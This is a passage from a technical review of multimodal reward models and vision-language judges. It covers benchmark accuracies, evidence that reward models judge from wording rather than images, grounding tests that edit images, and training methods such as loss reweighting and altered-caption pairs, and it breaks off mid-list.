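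On Multimodal RewardBench, Yang and colleagues report 82.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 64.6 for GPT-5. The GPT-5 score is surprisingly low, since the older GPT-4o scored about 71, and may reflect the prompt more than the model. R1-Reward, a trained model that writes out its reasoning, has a reported score of 82.2 percent. Even a reward model that outputs a single number can score quite differently when different teams test it. Skywork-VL-Reward scored 74.2 percent in the tests by Yang and colleagues but 65.7 in those by Chen and colleagues.

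On the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2, Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.5 percent, GPT-5 70.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 66.6. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Hu and colleagues put human accuracy above 90 percent, but that figure should be read with caution. Three annotators rated each pair in the image-generation and editing tasks, and the researchers discarded pairs on which the ratings were far apart or close to a tie. Agreement on the remaining pairs was 95.6 percent. The 69 percent agreement in LLaVA-RLHF suggests that people would agree less on unfiltered pairs. Annotators assessed the reasoning answers one at a time, so the 95.6 percent does not cover that task.

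VL-RewardBench reports an average Cohen's kappa of 0.70 between annotators on 100 pairs, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the annotators were choosing between two equally common labels, they agreed on 85 percent of the pairs. The best scores on hallucination are not far below that. But small models fail on these pairs, and people may not find the same pairs hard.

### Benchmarks that resemble the training data

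The hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench come from datasets that developers also use for training. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained on RLHF-V, RLAIF-V, and the two datasets that supply the benchmark's general questions. Even if a developer removes every test pair from the training set, the remaining pairs have the same kinds of answers and labels, so the benchmark is closer to an in-distribution test.

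Yang and colleagues' results may show this effect. When they trained their model on 73,000 examples, it scored 62.1 percent on VL-RewardBench. The main version, trained on 436,000 examples from ten datasets, scored 82.2 percent. On Multimodal RewardBench, however, the model scored 73.8 percent with the smaller training set and 73.2 percent with the larger one. The larger set may simply contain more pairs like those in VL-RewardBench.

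The scorer by Li, Fan and colleagues is better evidence of generalisation, because they trained it without human comparisons. It learned to score web captions higher than copies with inserted errors, such as a red fence changed to blue, and its training data shares no prompts with the benchmarks. It therefore cannot have reached 81.0 percent on hallucination by learning the habits of RLHF-V's annotators. However, POVID's rejected answers also contain inserted errors, so some of the test pairs were made in a similar way to the scorer's training pairs.

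### Trained reward models on answers from newer policies

Trained reward models look weaker when the answers come from recent models. Yang and colleagues built a test from 240 real user questions with images and had people rank the answers of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3-VL. The model acting as judge has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25 percent. GPT-5 scored 87.1 percent, the reward model by Yang and colleagues 62.5 percent, and Skywork-VL-Reward 52.9 percent. The reward model by Yang and colleagues had beaten GPT-5 on VL-RewardBench.

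The comparison may be biased towards GPT-5, because it judged some of its own answers and a judge can favour its own style. The questions also cover safety and reasoning, not just description. But Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern. On reasoning pairs with text answers about a single image, UnifiedReward scored 55.1 percent, barely above the 53.7 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was trained from. GPT-5 scored 83.8 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that many trained reward models do poorly because they learned from the outputs of older systems. Model size may also matter, since the larger Qwen3-VL-32B scored 69.9 percent without preference training for this purpose.

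Training and best-of-N selection require comparing answers from one policy, which could be harder than comparing answers from different models. In the image-generation and editing tasks, the leading judges were about 5 to 13 points less accurate on pairs from a single model. The reasoning task showed no consistent difference. GPT-5 scored 68.4 percent on pairs from one model and 70.8 percent on pairs from different models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.5 and 65.4 percent.

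### What the benchmarks leave out

Li, Wei and colleagues discarded pairs in which both answers were wrong and pairs with blurred or low-resolution images. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves few chances to test whether a reward model picks the less false of two wrong answers, or prefers an honest "the sign is unreadable" to a confident guess.

These benchmarks also change the answer while keeping the image fixed. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) point out in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* that the visually correct answer in such pairs is usually also the more fluent one, so a judge can be right without using the image. They instead kept the text fixed, starting with a chain of reasoning that contains one false claim about an image and then editing the image to make the claim true. For instance, if the text calls a red bar blue, the edit would turn the bar blue,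 and a judge that uses the image should change its verdict.

Their score is the share of verdicts that change after this edit, minus the share that change when they only re-save the image in another form. A judge that ignores the image scores 0 and one that always follows it scores 1. Across four sets of questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.70, GPT-4o 0.43 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.20. VisualPRM-8B, a reward model trained to score reasoning steps, averaged 0.57.

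A judge that uses images can still get a low score if it fails to notice the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore also checked whether each judge scored the correct text above the false text on the original picture. On one set of 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision did so every time, even though its score on the edited images was 0. A developer who used only the edited-image test would have rejected a judge that could detect the errors. The four sets contain only 242 items, so the averages are rough, but the method could be applied to much larger collections of preference pairs.

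Specialist images are also rare in these benchmarks. VL-RewardBench excludes questions that need more than graduate-level knowledge, and its hallucination pairs come from general-purpose datasets. The reasoning task in Multimodal RewardBench 2 draws on tests of perception, spatial reasoning and visual puzzles. Li, Wen and colleagues say that a reward model that relies on wording could fail badly on medical images and technical diagrams, but they tested neither. High accuracy on photographs of streets and kitchens is weak evidence that a reward model can tell a correct description of a chest X-ray from a false one.

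## Judging answers by their text instead of the image

A reward model can learn to pick the more accurate of two answers from their wording alone, because using any difference that predicts the label lowers the training loss. This shortcut works on new pairs from the same dataset but can fail on pairs from another. Li and colleagues trained reward models on VLFeedback, POVID or RLHF-V and tested them on the other two datasets. Text-only shortcuts would explain much of the accuracy the models lost.

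### Clues in the wording

Length is the most familiar clue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that an AI annotator following a rule to prefer longer answers matched 57.1 percent of the human choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7 percent in PRISM, two collections of comparisons between text chatbots. Some of this preference is reasonable, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user wanted. The paper cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two ways of reducing the influence of length also made reward models less accurate overall.

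When annotators compare answers for factual accuracy, a cautious answer will often win because it makes fewer claims that could be wrong. A reward model could then learn to favour phrases such as "it is unclear", even when the image is clear. It could also learn to favour confident detail, because annotators who miss an invented detail may prefer the answer that contains it.

Inserted errors tend to share a style, which a reward model can learn to recognise, much as the M-HalDetect classifier learned to recognise harmless analysis.

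### Removing the image

To measure how well the text alone predicts which answer people preferred, Li and colleagues trained a second set of reward models on the same pairs. These text-only models started from the same weights but received only the question and the answer, without the image. The table shows pairwise accuracy, in percent, on held-out pairs from the training dataset.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
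|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

The text-only models got at least 85 percent of the pairs right, though they never received an image to check claims against. On RLHF-V, having images raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, or six pairs out of 400.

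The last row shows the ordinary reward models, which were trained with images. They lost only 2.8 points on average when Li and colleagues removed the images at test time. So they could judge most of these pairs from the text alone, but this does not prove that they ignored the image when they had it. If the image and the wording both indicate the right answer, removing either one will change few verdicts.

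The text-only models did poorly on the other datasets, so much of what they had learned was specific to one dataset. But text-only accuracy on a dataset does not determine how well a reward model trained on it transfers to others. That accuracy was almost the same on VLFeedback and RLHF-V, yet the ordinary model trained on VLFeedback did eight points better on unfamiliar datasets than the one trained on RLHF-V. The kind of clue in the text probably matters more. A preference for clear, relevant answers is useful on almost any dataset, unlike a preference for text with traces of human editing.

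*mDPO* (2024) found something similar when training a policy directly on preference pairs. It applied DPO to Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, using 10,000 pairs either with or without their images. The model trained without images did about as well on MMHal-Bench, or even slightly better. That benchmark has only 96 questions, too few to detect a small benefit from the images, but a large one should have been visible.

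### Length explains only part of the effect

Always choosing the longer answer would be right for 59.8 percent of VLFeedback's training pairs and 67.8 percent of RLHF-V's. On POVID, where the preferred answer is longer in only 31.5 percent of pairs, choosing the shorter one would be right for up to 68 percent. The text-only models were far more accurate, so they must have used other clues as well.

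If the reward model trained on RLHF-V had learned only to prefer longer answers, it would have gotten about two thirds of POVID's pairs wrong. The actual model got 75 percent of them right.

Li and colleagues also removed test pairs until length no longer predicted which answer was preferred. The text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly, which confirms that they did not rely mainly on length. It does not show how well they would do after balanced training, because their training data was still unbalanced.

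### How POVID's inserted errors give the label away

Irrelevant description can give away the rejected answers in POVID. In an invented example, the question is what colour a bus is. The preferred answer is "The bus is red." The rejected answer is "The bus is red, and a man with a briefcase is waiting beside it", but there is no man in the picture. A reward model could reject the second answer because the image shows no man, or because a briefcase has nothing to do with the colour of a bus. Both methods give the right label, but the second, which relies on wording, is easier to learn.

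Suppose the true answer is "The bus is red, and it is parked beside a tree" and the wrong answer is "The bus is blue." A model that penalises irrelevant description will prefer the wrong answer.

When Li and colleagues reworded a single POVID pair, the text-only model failed along with the ordinary one, so both had probably learned the same shortcut.

### Measuring reliance on the shortcut

For a broader test, Li and colleagues used the text-only model as a stand-in for the shortcut. They took a test set from a different dataset and split it into pairs that the text-only model got right and pairs that it got wrong. They then measured the accuracy of the ordinary reward model, trained on the same data with images, on each part. The difference is their shortcut-failure measure, which they call Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD):

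$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}(\text{text-only model right}) - \text{Acc}(\text{text-only model wrong})$$

Here is the calculation for an invented test set of 100 pairs.

| Text-only model | Number of pairs | Ordinary model right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Wrong | 40 | 20 | 50% |

The measure is 40 points. The ordinary model does no better than chance when the wording is misleading, which can't be seen from its overall accuracy of 74 percent.

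In the six out-of-distribution tests, the measure ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. It would be 100 if the ordinary model always chose the same answer as the text-only model, and 0 if it judged every pair correctly.

The zero point assumes that all the labels are right. Suppose that 10 of 100 labels are wrong, and that the text-only model picks the truly better answer 70 percent of the time. It will agree with 66 labels, 3 of them wrong, and disagree with 34, 7 of them wrong. A perfect judge would then match 95 percent of the labels in the first group and 79 percent in the second, a difference of 16 points. Labelling errors alone could therefore explain the lowest of the six results, but an average of 39.5 would be much harder to explain this way.

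Even with a high value, we cannot tell why the model follows the wording. It may have learned to ignore the image, or it may be unable to see the detail that determines which answer is better and have only the text to go on. Some text clues are also legitimate. When two answers are equally accurate and differ only in helpfulness, a text-only model can correctly identify the more helpful one from its wording.

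### Judges that prefer the more informative answer

General vision-language models prompted to act as judges have a similar weakness. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested six such judges with and without images. Removing the image lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 points on VL-RewardBench. On an older benchmark, MLLM-as-a-Judge, the largest loss was 2.9 points, and two judges did slightly better without the image.

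In one of their examples, the question is what a park is called. One answer is that the image does not show the name. The other is a specific name, with the claim that it is inscribed on a bench. Human annotators preferred the first answer, but the judge chose the second. When Zou and colleagues asked the same model the question directly, it correctly replied that the name could not be determined.

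A test of this preference used GPT-4o to label, without the image, which answer in each pair was more informative. As a judge on MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o was right 85.3 percent of the time when the human-preferred answer was the more informative one, but only 26.3 percent of the time when it was the less informative one. This gap of 59 points fell to 44.6 when the two answers had similar lengths, so the preference for more informative answers was not just a preference for longer text.

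The problem is hard to see in GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 66.5 percent, because the more informative answer was the right choice in 68 percent of the pairs. In a version of the benchmark where the more informative answer was the right choice in half the pairs, judges were right only about 55 percent of the time.

These figures probably overstate how far the judges departed from their instructions. Standard judging prompts list helpfulness, depth and detail as criteria alongside accuracy, so a judge that favours an informative answer is partly following the prompt. Under LLaVA-RLHF's rule, which puts factual accuracy first, many of the same choices would be errors.

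The judges made some use of the image. It helped them more on pairs where the less informative answer was correct, which is where checking matters most. A small average loss from removing the image can therefore hide a larger loss on these difficult pairs.

### Blank images and wrong images

In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) define visual grounding failure as above-chance accuracy from a judge whose scores are about the same with and without the image. They tested Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model, with the correct images, with images from other questions, and with a blank grey square. Its accuracy was close to chance with either substitute.

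These test pairs were very different from the ones on which the text-only reward models had high accuracy, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Kumar and colleagues used the image-editing and reasoning tasks from Multimodal RewardBench 2. In image editing, the answers are pictures, so removing the images removes most of what the judge has to compare.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the judge preferred the same answer after they swapped the order of the two. It was most consistent with the correct images, less consistent with the blank square, and least consistent with images from other questions. They suggest that a judge with no image makes up observations that may happen to fit the answers, whereas a judge with the wrong image describes it accurately and then finds that the answers do not match it.

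A blank image can also change a judge's verdicts for reasons unrelated to checking claims. Khanbayov and Kurban found that four commercial judges changed 77 percent of their verdicts when the image was blank, but only 57 percent when it came from another question. Four open models changed 24 percent with a blank image and 41 percent with a wrong one. The commercial judges seem to respond strongly to the absence of an image, which is different from using an image's content.

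### Changing the image and keeping the text fixed

Khanbayov and Kurban's image-editing test is more precise. The edit makes a false claim in a fixed chain of reasoning true, so a judge that uses the image should change its verdict. They call the result the Verdict Grounding Score (VGS):

$$\text{VGS} = \Delta_{\text{flip}} - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of verdicts that change after the edit and $\Delta_{\text{null}}$ is the share that change when the original image is only re-saved.

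Such a test is difficult to make without leaving clues in the text. One set of questions uses a map of the United States with one state highlighted and asks for that state's capital. In the first version, the reasoning named the state, so a judge could spot a wrong capital from its knowledge of geography. Khanbayov and Kurban removed the name, but the question still contained it. After they fixed that too, a judge could still spot the false capital because it was usually missing from the four answer options. These fixes reduced the set from 48 questions to 22. Ordinary preference pairs probably contain many text clues, since even researchers who were trying to remove them needed several attempts.

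### The perceptibility confound

A low VGS can come from a judge that ignores images or from one that normally uses them but missed this edit. Khanbayov and Kurban call this the perceptibility confound. People can miss edits too. Khanbayov and Kurban excluded a set of edited photographs because only 70 percent of the edits passed human review, and in 16 of the 30 failures the new colour was not noticeable.

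The check on the original image helps to distinguish a judge that uses the image from one that relies on the text alone. If the wording doesn't reveal which text is correct, a judge that ignores the image should score the correct text above the false text no more than half the time, so a higher rate shows that the judge uses the image.

The two tests together give an estimate of how many edits a judge misses. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of original images in which the judge reads the relevant detail correctly, and $\pi_2$ the same share for edited images. Under Khanbayov and Kurban's assumptions, the detection rate equals $\pi_1$ and $\Delta_{\text{flip}}$ equals $\pi_2$, so

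$$\pi_1 - \pi_2 = (\text{detection rate} - \text{VGS}) - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

On 100 charts, for example, GPT-4o had a detection rate of 0.58. It changed 35 percent of its verdicts after the edit and 8 percent after re-saving, so its VGS was 0.27. The difference is $0.58 - 0.27 - 0.08 = 0.23$, so GPT-4o read the original detail correctly 23 percentage points more often than the edited one.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four sets of questions, giving 36 results. The detection rate was at least as high as the VGS in 35 of them, and above one half in 27. In the two larger sets, the typical judge acted on only 54 edited details for every 100 it could read in the originals. Six results were false alarms, with a VGS below 0.20 but a detection rate above one half.

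The theory came after most of these results, so Khanbayov and Kurban also made a prediction for a judge they had not yet tested, Qwen3-VL-8B. Its detection rate was higher than its VGS on all four sets, as they had predicted.

The evidence that judges missed the edits is weaker than these figures suggest. The formula assumes that a judge never misreads the original detail as the inserted false value. This can't hold for yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, and one of the two larger sets consists of such questions. For the charts alone, the published figures imply a median of about 60 percent instead of 54. Khanbayov and Kurban also varied how much they changed a bar in a chart, and three of four judges did not respond more to larger changes, even though these should be easier to notice.

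The most striking false alarm, Llama-3.2-Vision's VGS of 0 on the maps, has another explanation. Its average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edit, but individual scores rarely crossed the cut-off for a different verdict. For a reward model that outputs a number, comparing the scores themselves would be better.

Neither measure reliably predicted how often a judge would choose a visually wrong answer from a larger set of candidates. On the charts, that rate ranged from 11 to 71 percent across judges.

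### What the confound changes about the text-only results

The perceptibility confound does not affect the text-only models' results, because these models had no image to misread. Their accuracy shows that most of the labels in these datasets can be predicted from the wording alone.

A high shortcut-failure measure doesn't establish that a reward model trained with images ignores them, since the model may use the image but miss the relevant detail. Khanbayov and Kurban's detection rates make it plausible that many judges use images to some extent. However, the only trained reward model they tested was VisualPRM-8B, which scores steps of reasoning. They did not test a model trained on POVID. That model's accuracy was perfect with images and 99.5 percent without them, so there is little reason to think that it learned to check claims.

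### Biased data, hard-to-learn images or weak perception

Reward models may use shortcuts because biased training pairs reward them for it. The text-only experiments are strong evidence that the data makes such shortcuts possible. But biased preference datasets can't easily explain why general models never trained as reward models also favour informative false answers, unless their earlier training contained similar biases.

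Another explanation is that image features are harder to learn than patterns in the text, so the model learns the text patterns first. When Li and colleagues used more sub-images, the shortcut-failure measure generally fell for the reward models trained on POVID and RLHF-V, although it barely changed between 6 and 12 sub-images. This fits the explanation, but finer detail also helps a model with weak perception, so the result is consistent with either explanation.

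Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, distinguished judges' failures to perceive visual details from failures to use what they can perceive. They gave judges a correct answer and a copy with a false visual claim but otherwise plausible reasoning. Whenever a judge failed to score the correct answer higher, they asked it directly about the visual detail. They counted the failure as weak perception if the judge replied incorrectly, while a correct reply meant that it could perceive the detail but had followed the answer's text instead.

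| Judge | Weak perception | Followed the text | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |

Both problems are common, and in more than half of the errors the judge could answer the direct question. Some of those replies may have been lucky guesses, which would make weak perception more common than the table indicates. The judges' accuracy was much higher, above 80 percent, when the reasoning was also faulty. This suggests that they often reject a bad answer because of flaws in its text.

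Kumar and colleagues suggest that a judge may fail to use a detail it can read because a model attends less to the image as it writes more text, and a judge gives its score at the end. They cite research in which a model invented objects in long captions but, when asked directly, correctly said the objects were not there. This explanation may apply less to a reward model that outputs a single number, since it does not write a long verdict first.

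Park and colleagues' method could also settle the question for the reward models trained on VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. Researchers could take the pairs where misleading text leads these models to choose the wrong answer, and ask the original InternVL2-8B about the image details that determine which answer is better. If it answers correctly, the information was available and training failed to make use of it. If it can't, removing text clues from the training pairs will not be enough, because the model also needs to extract more information from the image.

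## Training methods that make the image matter

The Bradley-Terry loss favours any pattern that predicts the label, so a reward model is more likely to learn to check the image when the wording alone does not predict the label well. Developers can arrange this by reweighting the training pairs or by building pairs whose wording reveals little about the label. They can also make a judge describe the image before it gives a score.

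### Giving more weight to pairs that the wording gets wrong

Li, Wen and colleagues train the main reward model and a text-only model side by side on the same pairs. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the main model's Bradley-Terry loss on a pair and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the text-only model's, they multiply the main model's loss by

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

The gradient computation treats $w$ as a constant, so the main model cannot lower its loss by changing the weight. The text-only model trains with the ordinary loss and is discarded at the end.

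Suppose the main model has a loss of 0.20 on each of two pairs, so it gives the right label a probability of 82 percent. In the first pair, the wording favours the wrong answer and the text-only loss is 1.50, so the weight is $1.50/1.70 = 0.88$. In the second, the wording reveals the right answer and the text-only loss is 0.05, so the weight is $0.05/0.25 = 0.20$, less than a quarter of the first pair's weight.

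When training starts, neither model can tell the answers apart, so both losses are about 0.69 and every weight is about 0.5. The weights spread out as the text-only model learns patterns in the dataset. Li, Wen and colleagues make only one pass over the data, so each weight comes from models that have not yet trained on that pair. A high text-only loss therefore means that patterns learned from other pairs fail on this one.

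The formula comes from *Learning from Failure*, a paper on image classification by Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020). They trained one classifier to rely on a shortcut and a second to concentrate on the images that the first got wrong. One test used handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit in 99.5 percent of the training images. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, their method raised accuracy from 35.3 to 63.4 percent. To make the first classifier rely on the shortcut, they needed a special loss that emphasises examples it already classifies easily. Li, Wen and colleagues get the same effect by removing the image.

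Nam and colleagues also found that a shortcut does harm only when it is easier to learn than the real task. When colours matched digits in the training data, a classifier trained to recognise digits performed very badly, but one trained to recognise colours was unharmed. This fits the explanation that reward models learn patterns in the text first because images are harder to learn from.

### What happens to a mislabelled pair

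A wrong label also gives the text-only model a high loss. Suppose an annotator clicked the wrong button and both models favour the better answer, with losses of 2.00 for the main model and 1.50 for the text-only model. The mislabelled pair gets a weight of $1.50/3.50 = 0.43$, about twice that of the pair whose wording reveals the label.

The effect on training also depends on the factor $1-p$ in the gradient, where $p$ is the probability the main model gives the label. The table shows this factor before and after weighting.

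| Pair | Weight | Ordinary gradient factor | Weighted gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording misleads, label right | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Wording gives the label away | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Label wrong | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.37 |

In ordinary training, the wrong label has about five times the influence of either correct one. With reweighting, the wrong label has ten times the influence of the easy pair but only about twice that of the pair that needs the image. The overall effect depends on how many pairs of each kind the dataset contains. In an invented dataset with 80 easy pairs, 10 that need the image and 10 wrong labels, reweighting raises the influence of pairs that need the image from 7 to 19 percent of the total, but it also raises that of wrong labels from 35 to 45 percent.

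The problem gets worse if the main model memorises the wrong label. Its loss might fall to 0.20 while the text-only loss stays at 1.50. The weight would then be 0.88, the same as for a pair where the image is essential. Training for a single pass over the data makes memorisation less likely.

According to *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023), training with the original method of Nam and colleagues collapsed after a few iterations when 1 percent of the labels were random. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022) reports that methods of this kind performed worse than ordinary training as the share of wrong labels rose. Those experiments used image classifiers. A text-only reward model may be less affected because nothing deliberately exaggerates its bias. Still, LLaVA-RLHF's annotators agreed only 69 percent of the time, so I would be wary of reweighting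 comparisons like theirs without a second opinion on the pairs with high text-only losses.

### How much reweighting helps

Reweighting raised average out-of-distribution accuracy from 68.1 to 78.5 percent, while average in-distribution accuracy fell from 91.4 to 90.2 percent. A small in-distribution loss is expected, because the shortcut works there. The out-of-distribution gain is large compared with the half point from using 26 times as many VLFeedback questions. The gain was smaller for smaller models, at 6.4 points with 2 billion parameters and 6.8 points with 4 billion.

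The shortcut-failure measure also fell in all six out-of-distribution tests. This drop is weaker evidence than the accuracy gain, because the measure uses the same kind of text-only model that supplies the training weights. Best-of-64 selection also improved.

Reweighting cannot add pairs that a dataset lacks. The text-only model trained on POVID got only about 2 of 400 test pairs wrong. At that rate, about 80 of the 16,336 training pairs would still need the image once the model had learned the shortcut. Reweighting also gives a low weight to pairs where the wording is legitimate evidence, such as when two answers are equally accurate but one is more helpful.

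### Pairs that differ in one fact

Li, Fan and colleagues (October 2026) instead build pairs whose wording gives few clues to which answer is preferred. They start with a detailed human-written caption, and a short program changes one word that describes a colour, number, size or position. For example, "two brown horses beside a red fence" becomes "two brown horses beside a blue fence". The original is the preferred answer and the altered copy is the rejected one, so nobody has to compare them. Both have the same author, style and length. The program makes 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

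In the set of 15,000 pairs used for most of the experiments, half have a small substitution like the one in this example, and 15 percent have every such word changed. In another 17 percent, the caption continues with the end of a different one. A further 10 percent have sentences reordered and some dropped, and 8 percent use the caption of another image. Both captions are therefore the same length in about two thirds of the pairs, and the rejected captions are about 5 percent shorter on average. Using only word substitutions worked slightly better, scoring 70.9 percent on VL-RewardBench compared with 67.9 percent for the mixture. Changing about 14 words instead of one made almost no difference.

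They train only a linear head and freeze the rest of the model, Qwen3-VL. The head reads the average hidden state over the answer's tokens:

$$r = w^\top \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y} h_t$$

In the 2-billion-parameter model, $w$ has 2,048 numbers. The hidden states come from an intermediate layer, which is four layers below the top in the smallest model and twelve below in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 5.8 points higher on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench with an intermediate layer than with the last layer.

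### Why captions of other images do not work

An even simpler method is to use another image's caption as the rejected answer. A model with 2 billion parameters learned to tell such pairs apart with 99 percent accuracy, but it scored 55.9 percent on Multimodal RewardBench, no better than the untrained model's 56.3 percent. Training on altered captions of the same image gave a score of 58.2 percent.

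A simple model explains the problem. Suppose every caption has a topic $t$ and a version $c$, either accurate or inaccurate, and the share of accurate captions is the same for every image and topic. The best score for telling an image's own captions from randomly drawn ones is

$$\log \frac{p(t \mid I)\,p(c)}{p(t)\,p(c)} = \log \frac{p(t \mid I)}{p(t)}$$

The accuracy term cancels, so accurate and inaccurate captions about horses get the same score. If the rejected caption instead keeps the topic but swaps an accurate version for an inaccurate one, or the reverse, the optimal reward for the accurate version exceeds that for the inaccurate version by $\log(\eta/(1-\eta))$, where $\eta$ is the share of original captions that are accurate. When 90 percent of the originals are accurate, the gap is 2.2, so the method can tolerate some errors in them.

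Real captions do not follow this model exactly. Captions mention a red fence more often when the picture shows one, so a perfect scorer could learn something about colour from other images' captions. But the horses alone are enough to decide nearly every comparison, which leaves very little gradient for learning about the fence.

### Clues that remain in the wording

Li, Fan and colleagues also trained a head to prefer human captions to the policy's captions of the same images. It scored 36 percent on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and in best-of-16 selection it chose captions with more hallucinations than random selection did. The head had learned to recognise human writing. Training on RLHF-V's corrected answers carries a smaller risk of the same problem.

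Altering captions did not remove the influence of length. Each training step compares every original caption in a group of eight with every altered caption in the group, scoring each caption with its own image. Only 8 of these 64 comparisons are between captions of the same image, and in the other 56 the captions can differ in length by any amount. Comparing captions of different images helps make scores comparable across images, which ordinary preference pairs don't do, but it also means the head can learn to reward or penalise length. On the benchmark's safety pairs about bias, the 2-billion-parameter head penalised length and the 8-billion-parameter head rewarded it.

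A head could also learn to recognise edited text. To test for this, Li, Fan and colleagues made edits that kept the caption true. The 2-billion-parameter head scored the original higher 51 percent of the time, so it showed no general bias against edited text. The larger head scored the original higher only 29 percent of the time, which is harder to explain.

Some substitutions may also produce unlikely text, such as "purple motorcycle" instead of "black motorcycle". Training a text-only head on the same pairs would show how often the wording alone is enough to identify the preferred response.

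### Two heads with the same benchmark score

Because everything except the head stays frozen, a given set of pairs has a single best head once training includes a penalty on large weights. If $d$ is the preferred answer's average hidden state minus the rejected answer's, the best head is

$$w^* = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)\,d\big]$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $\beta$ is a scaling constant in the loss. The head is thus an average of the differences between preferred and rejected answers, with more weight on pairs that it still gets wrong. The optimiser in the experiments does not follow this formula exactly, but the formula shows why the choice of pairs matters so much.

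This helps to explain why two heads scored almost the same on Multimodal RewardBench but differed by 6.4 points on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs. Li, Fan and colleagues sorted the altered captions by how much the change lowered CLIP's image-text similarity score, then trained one head on the quarter with the largest drops and the other on the quarter with the smallest. The head trained on the largest drops was better at judging hallucinations but 6.6 points worse on reasoning pairs.

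The difference may not come from how visible the altered detail is, because the two training sets also differ in where the error appears in the caption. CLIP processes at most 77 tokens, and the captions average 150 words, so in 43 percent of the pairs the change fell past CLIP's limit. The quarter with the smallest drops consists of such pairs.

### Choosing among a policy's own answers

A good benchmark score did not make a head useful for best-of-N selection. Li, Fan and colleagues drew 16 candidates for each prompt and measured how often the selected caption mentioned an object that was not in the image. Averaged over four combinations of prompts and policies, the rate was 39.7 percent when the 8-billion-parameter head chose the caption, compared with 37.1 percent for a single caption written at temperature zero. Always choosing the best candidate would have given 7.7 percent.

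They also tested 500 hard questions with an 8-billion-parameter policy that was often confidently wrong. The 2-billion-parameter head chose a correct answer 77.6 percent of the time and the 8-billion-parameter head 74.0 percent, even though the larger head had scored higher on VL-RewardBench. Choosing the most common answer gave 66.8 percent. But choosing the answer with the highest likelihood under an untrained 2-billion-parameter model gave 76.0 percent, so training the head added little.

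A further experiment suggests why the heads failed on captions. When Li, Fan and colleagues added copies of the policy's captions with one error inserted, the heads scored the original above its copy at least 93 percent of the time. However, the gap was usually small compared with the spread of scores among the 16 candidates. A head can detect a false word when the captions are otherwise identical, but separately written captions differ in many other ways that can outweigh the error.

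To fix this, they retrained the head on the policy's own mistakes. They checked captions against the objects people had marked in each image, and checked answers to questions against an answer key. This gave 3,462 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect response to the same prompt. With the retrained head, the share of selected captions that mentioned an absent object fell to 32.1 percent, 5.1 points below the share for the single caption.

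The training pairs came from the same pools of candidates as this test, so the result on a second set of captioning prompts, which were not used in training, is more reliable. On those prompts, the rate fell by 4.1 points. The labels and the measure of success both came from the same list of objects, so the result does not cover errors about colour or number, or show whether the captions became less informative.

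The retrained head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9 to 61.5 percent. A developer who chose a head by this score would have picked the one that was less useful for captions.

Training the policy itself gave a less clear result. After DPO on pairs chosen by a head, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 44.6 to 39.0 percent. DPO on random pairs of the policy's own captions lowered it to 41.2 percent, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on which caption the head preferred.

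### What this implies for human comparisons

The study trained the heads without human comparisons, and the largest head did well on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs. Human comparisons therefore do not seem necessary for teaching a model to notice a false detail in otherwise similar text. People still contributed by writing the original captions, marking objects in images and labelling the benchmark that the researchers used to choose a layer.

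Human comparisons may still be valuable. The closest competitor in the experiments was RLAIF-V, whose labels come from AI models, so the study did not measure how much careful human labels would have helped. Altered captions beat RLAIF-V when only the head was trainable. But when Li, Fan and colleagues trained the whole language model on RLAIF-V, it scored 61.3 percent on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 58.4 percent for the head trained on the mixture of altered captions.

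A reward model also cannot learn from altered captions which of two accurate answers is more helpful, or whether one small error is worse than leaving out half of the picture. This may be why the largest head did so poorly on VL-RewardBench's general questions. Human judgement is probably more useful for these choices, and for answers from the policy developers intend to use, than for simple errors that a program can insert.

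### Making a judge describe the image first

Kumar and colleagues changed what a generative judge writes. Their judge, MJ1, starts from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. It works through five steps:

1. Describe what the images show.
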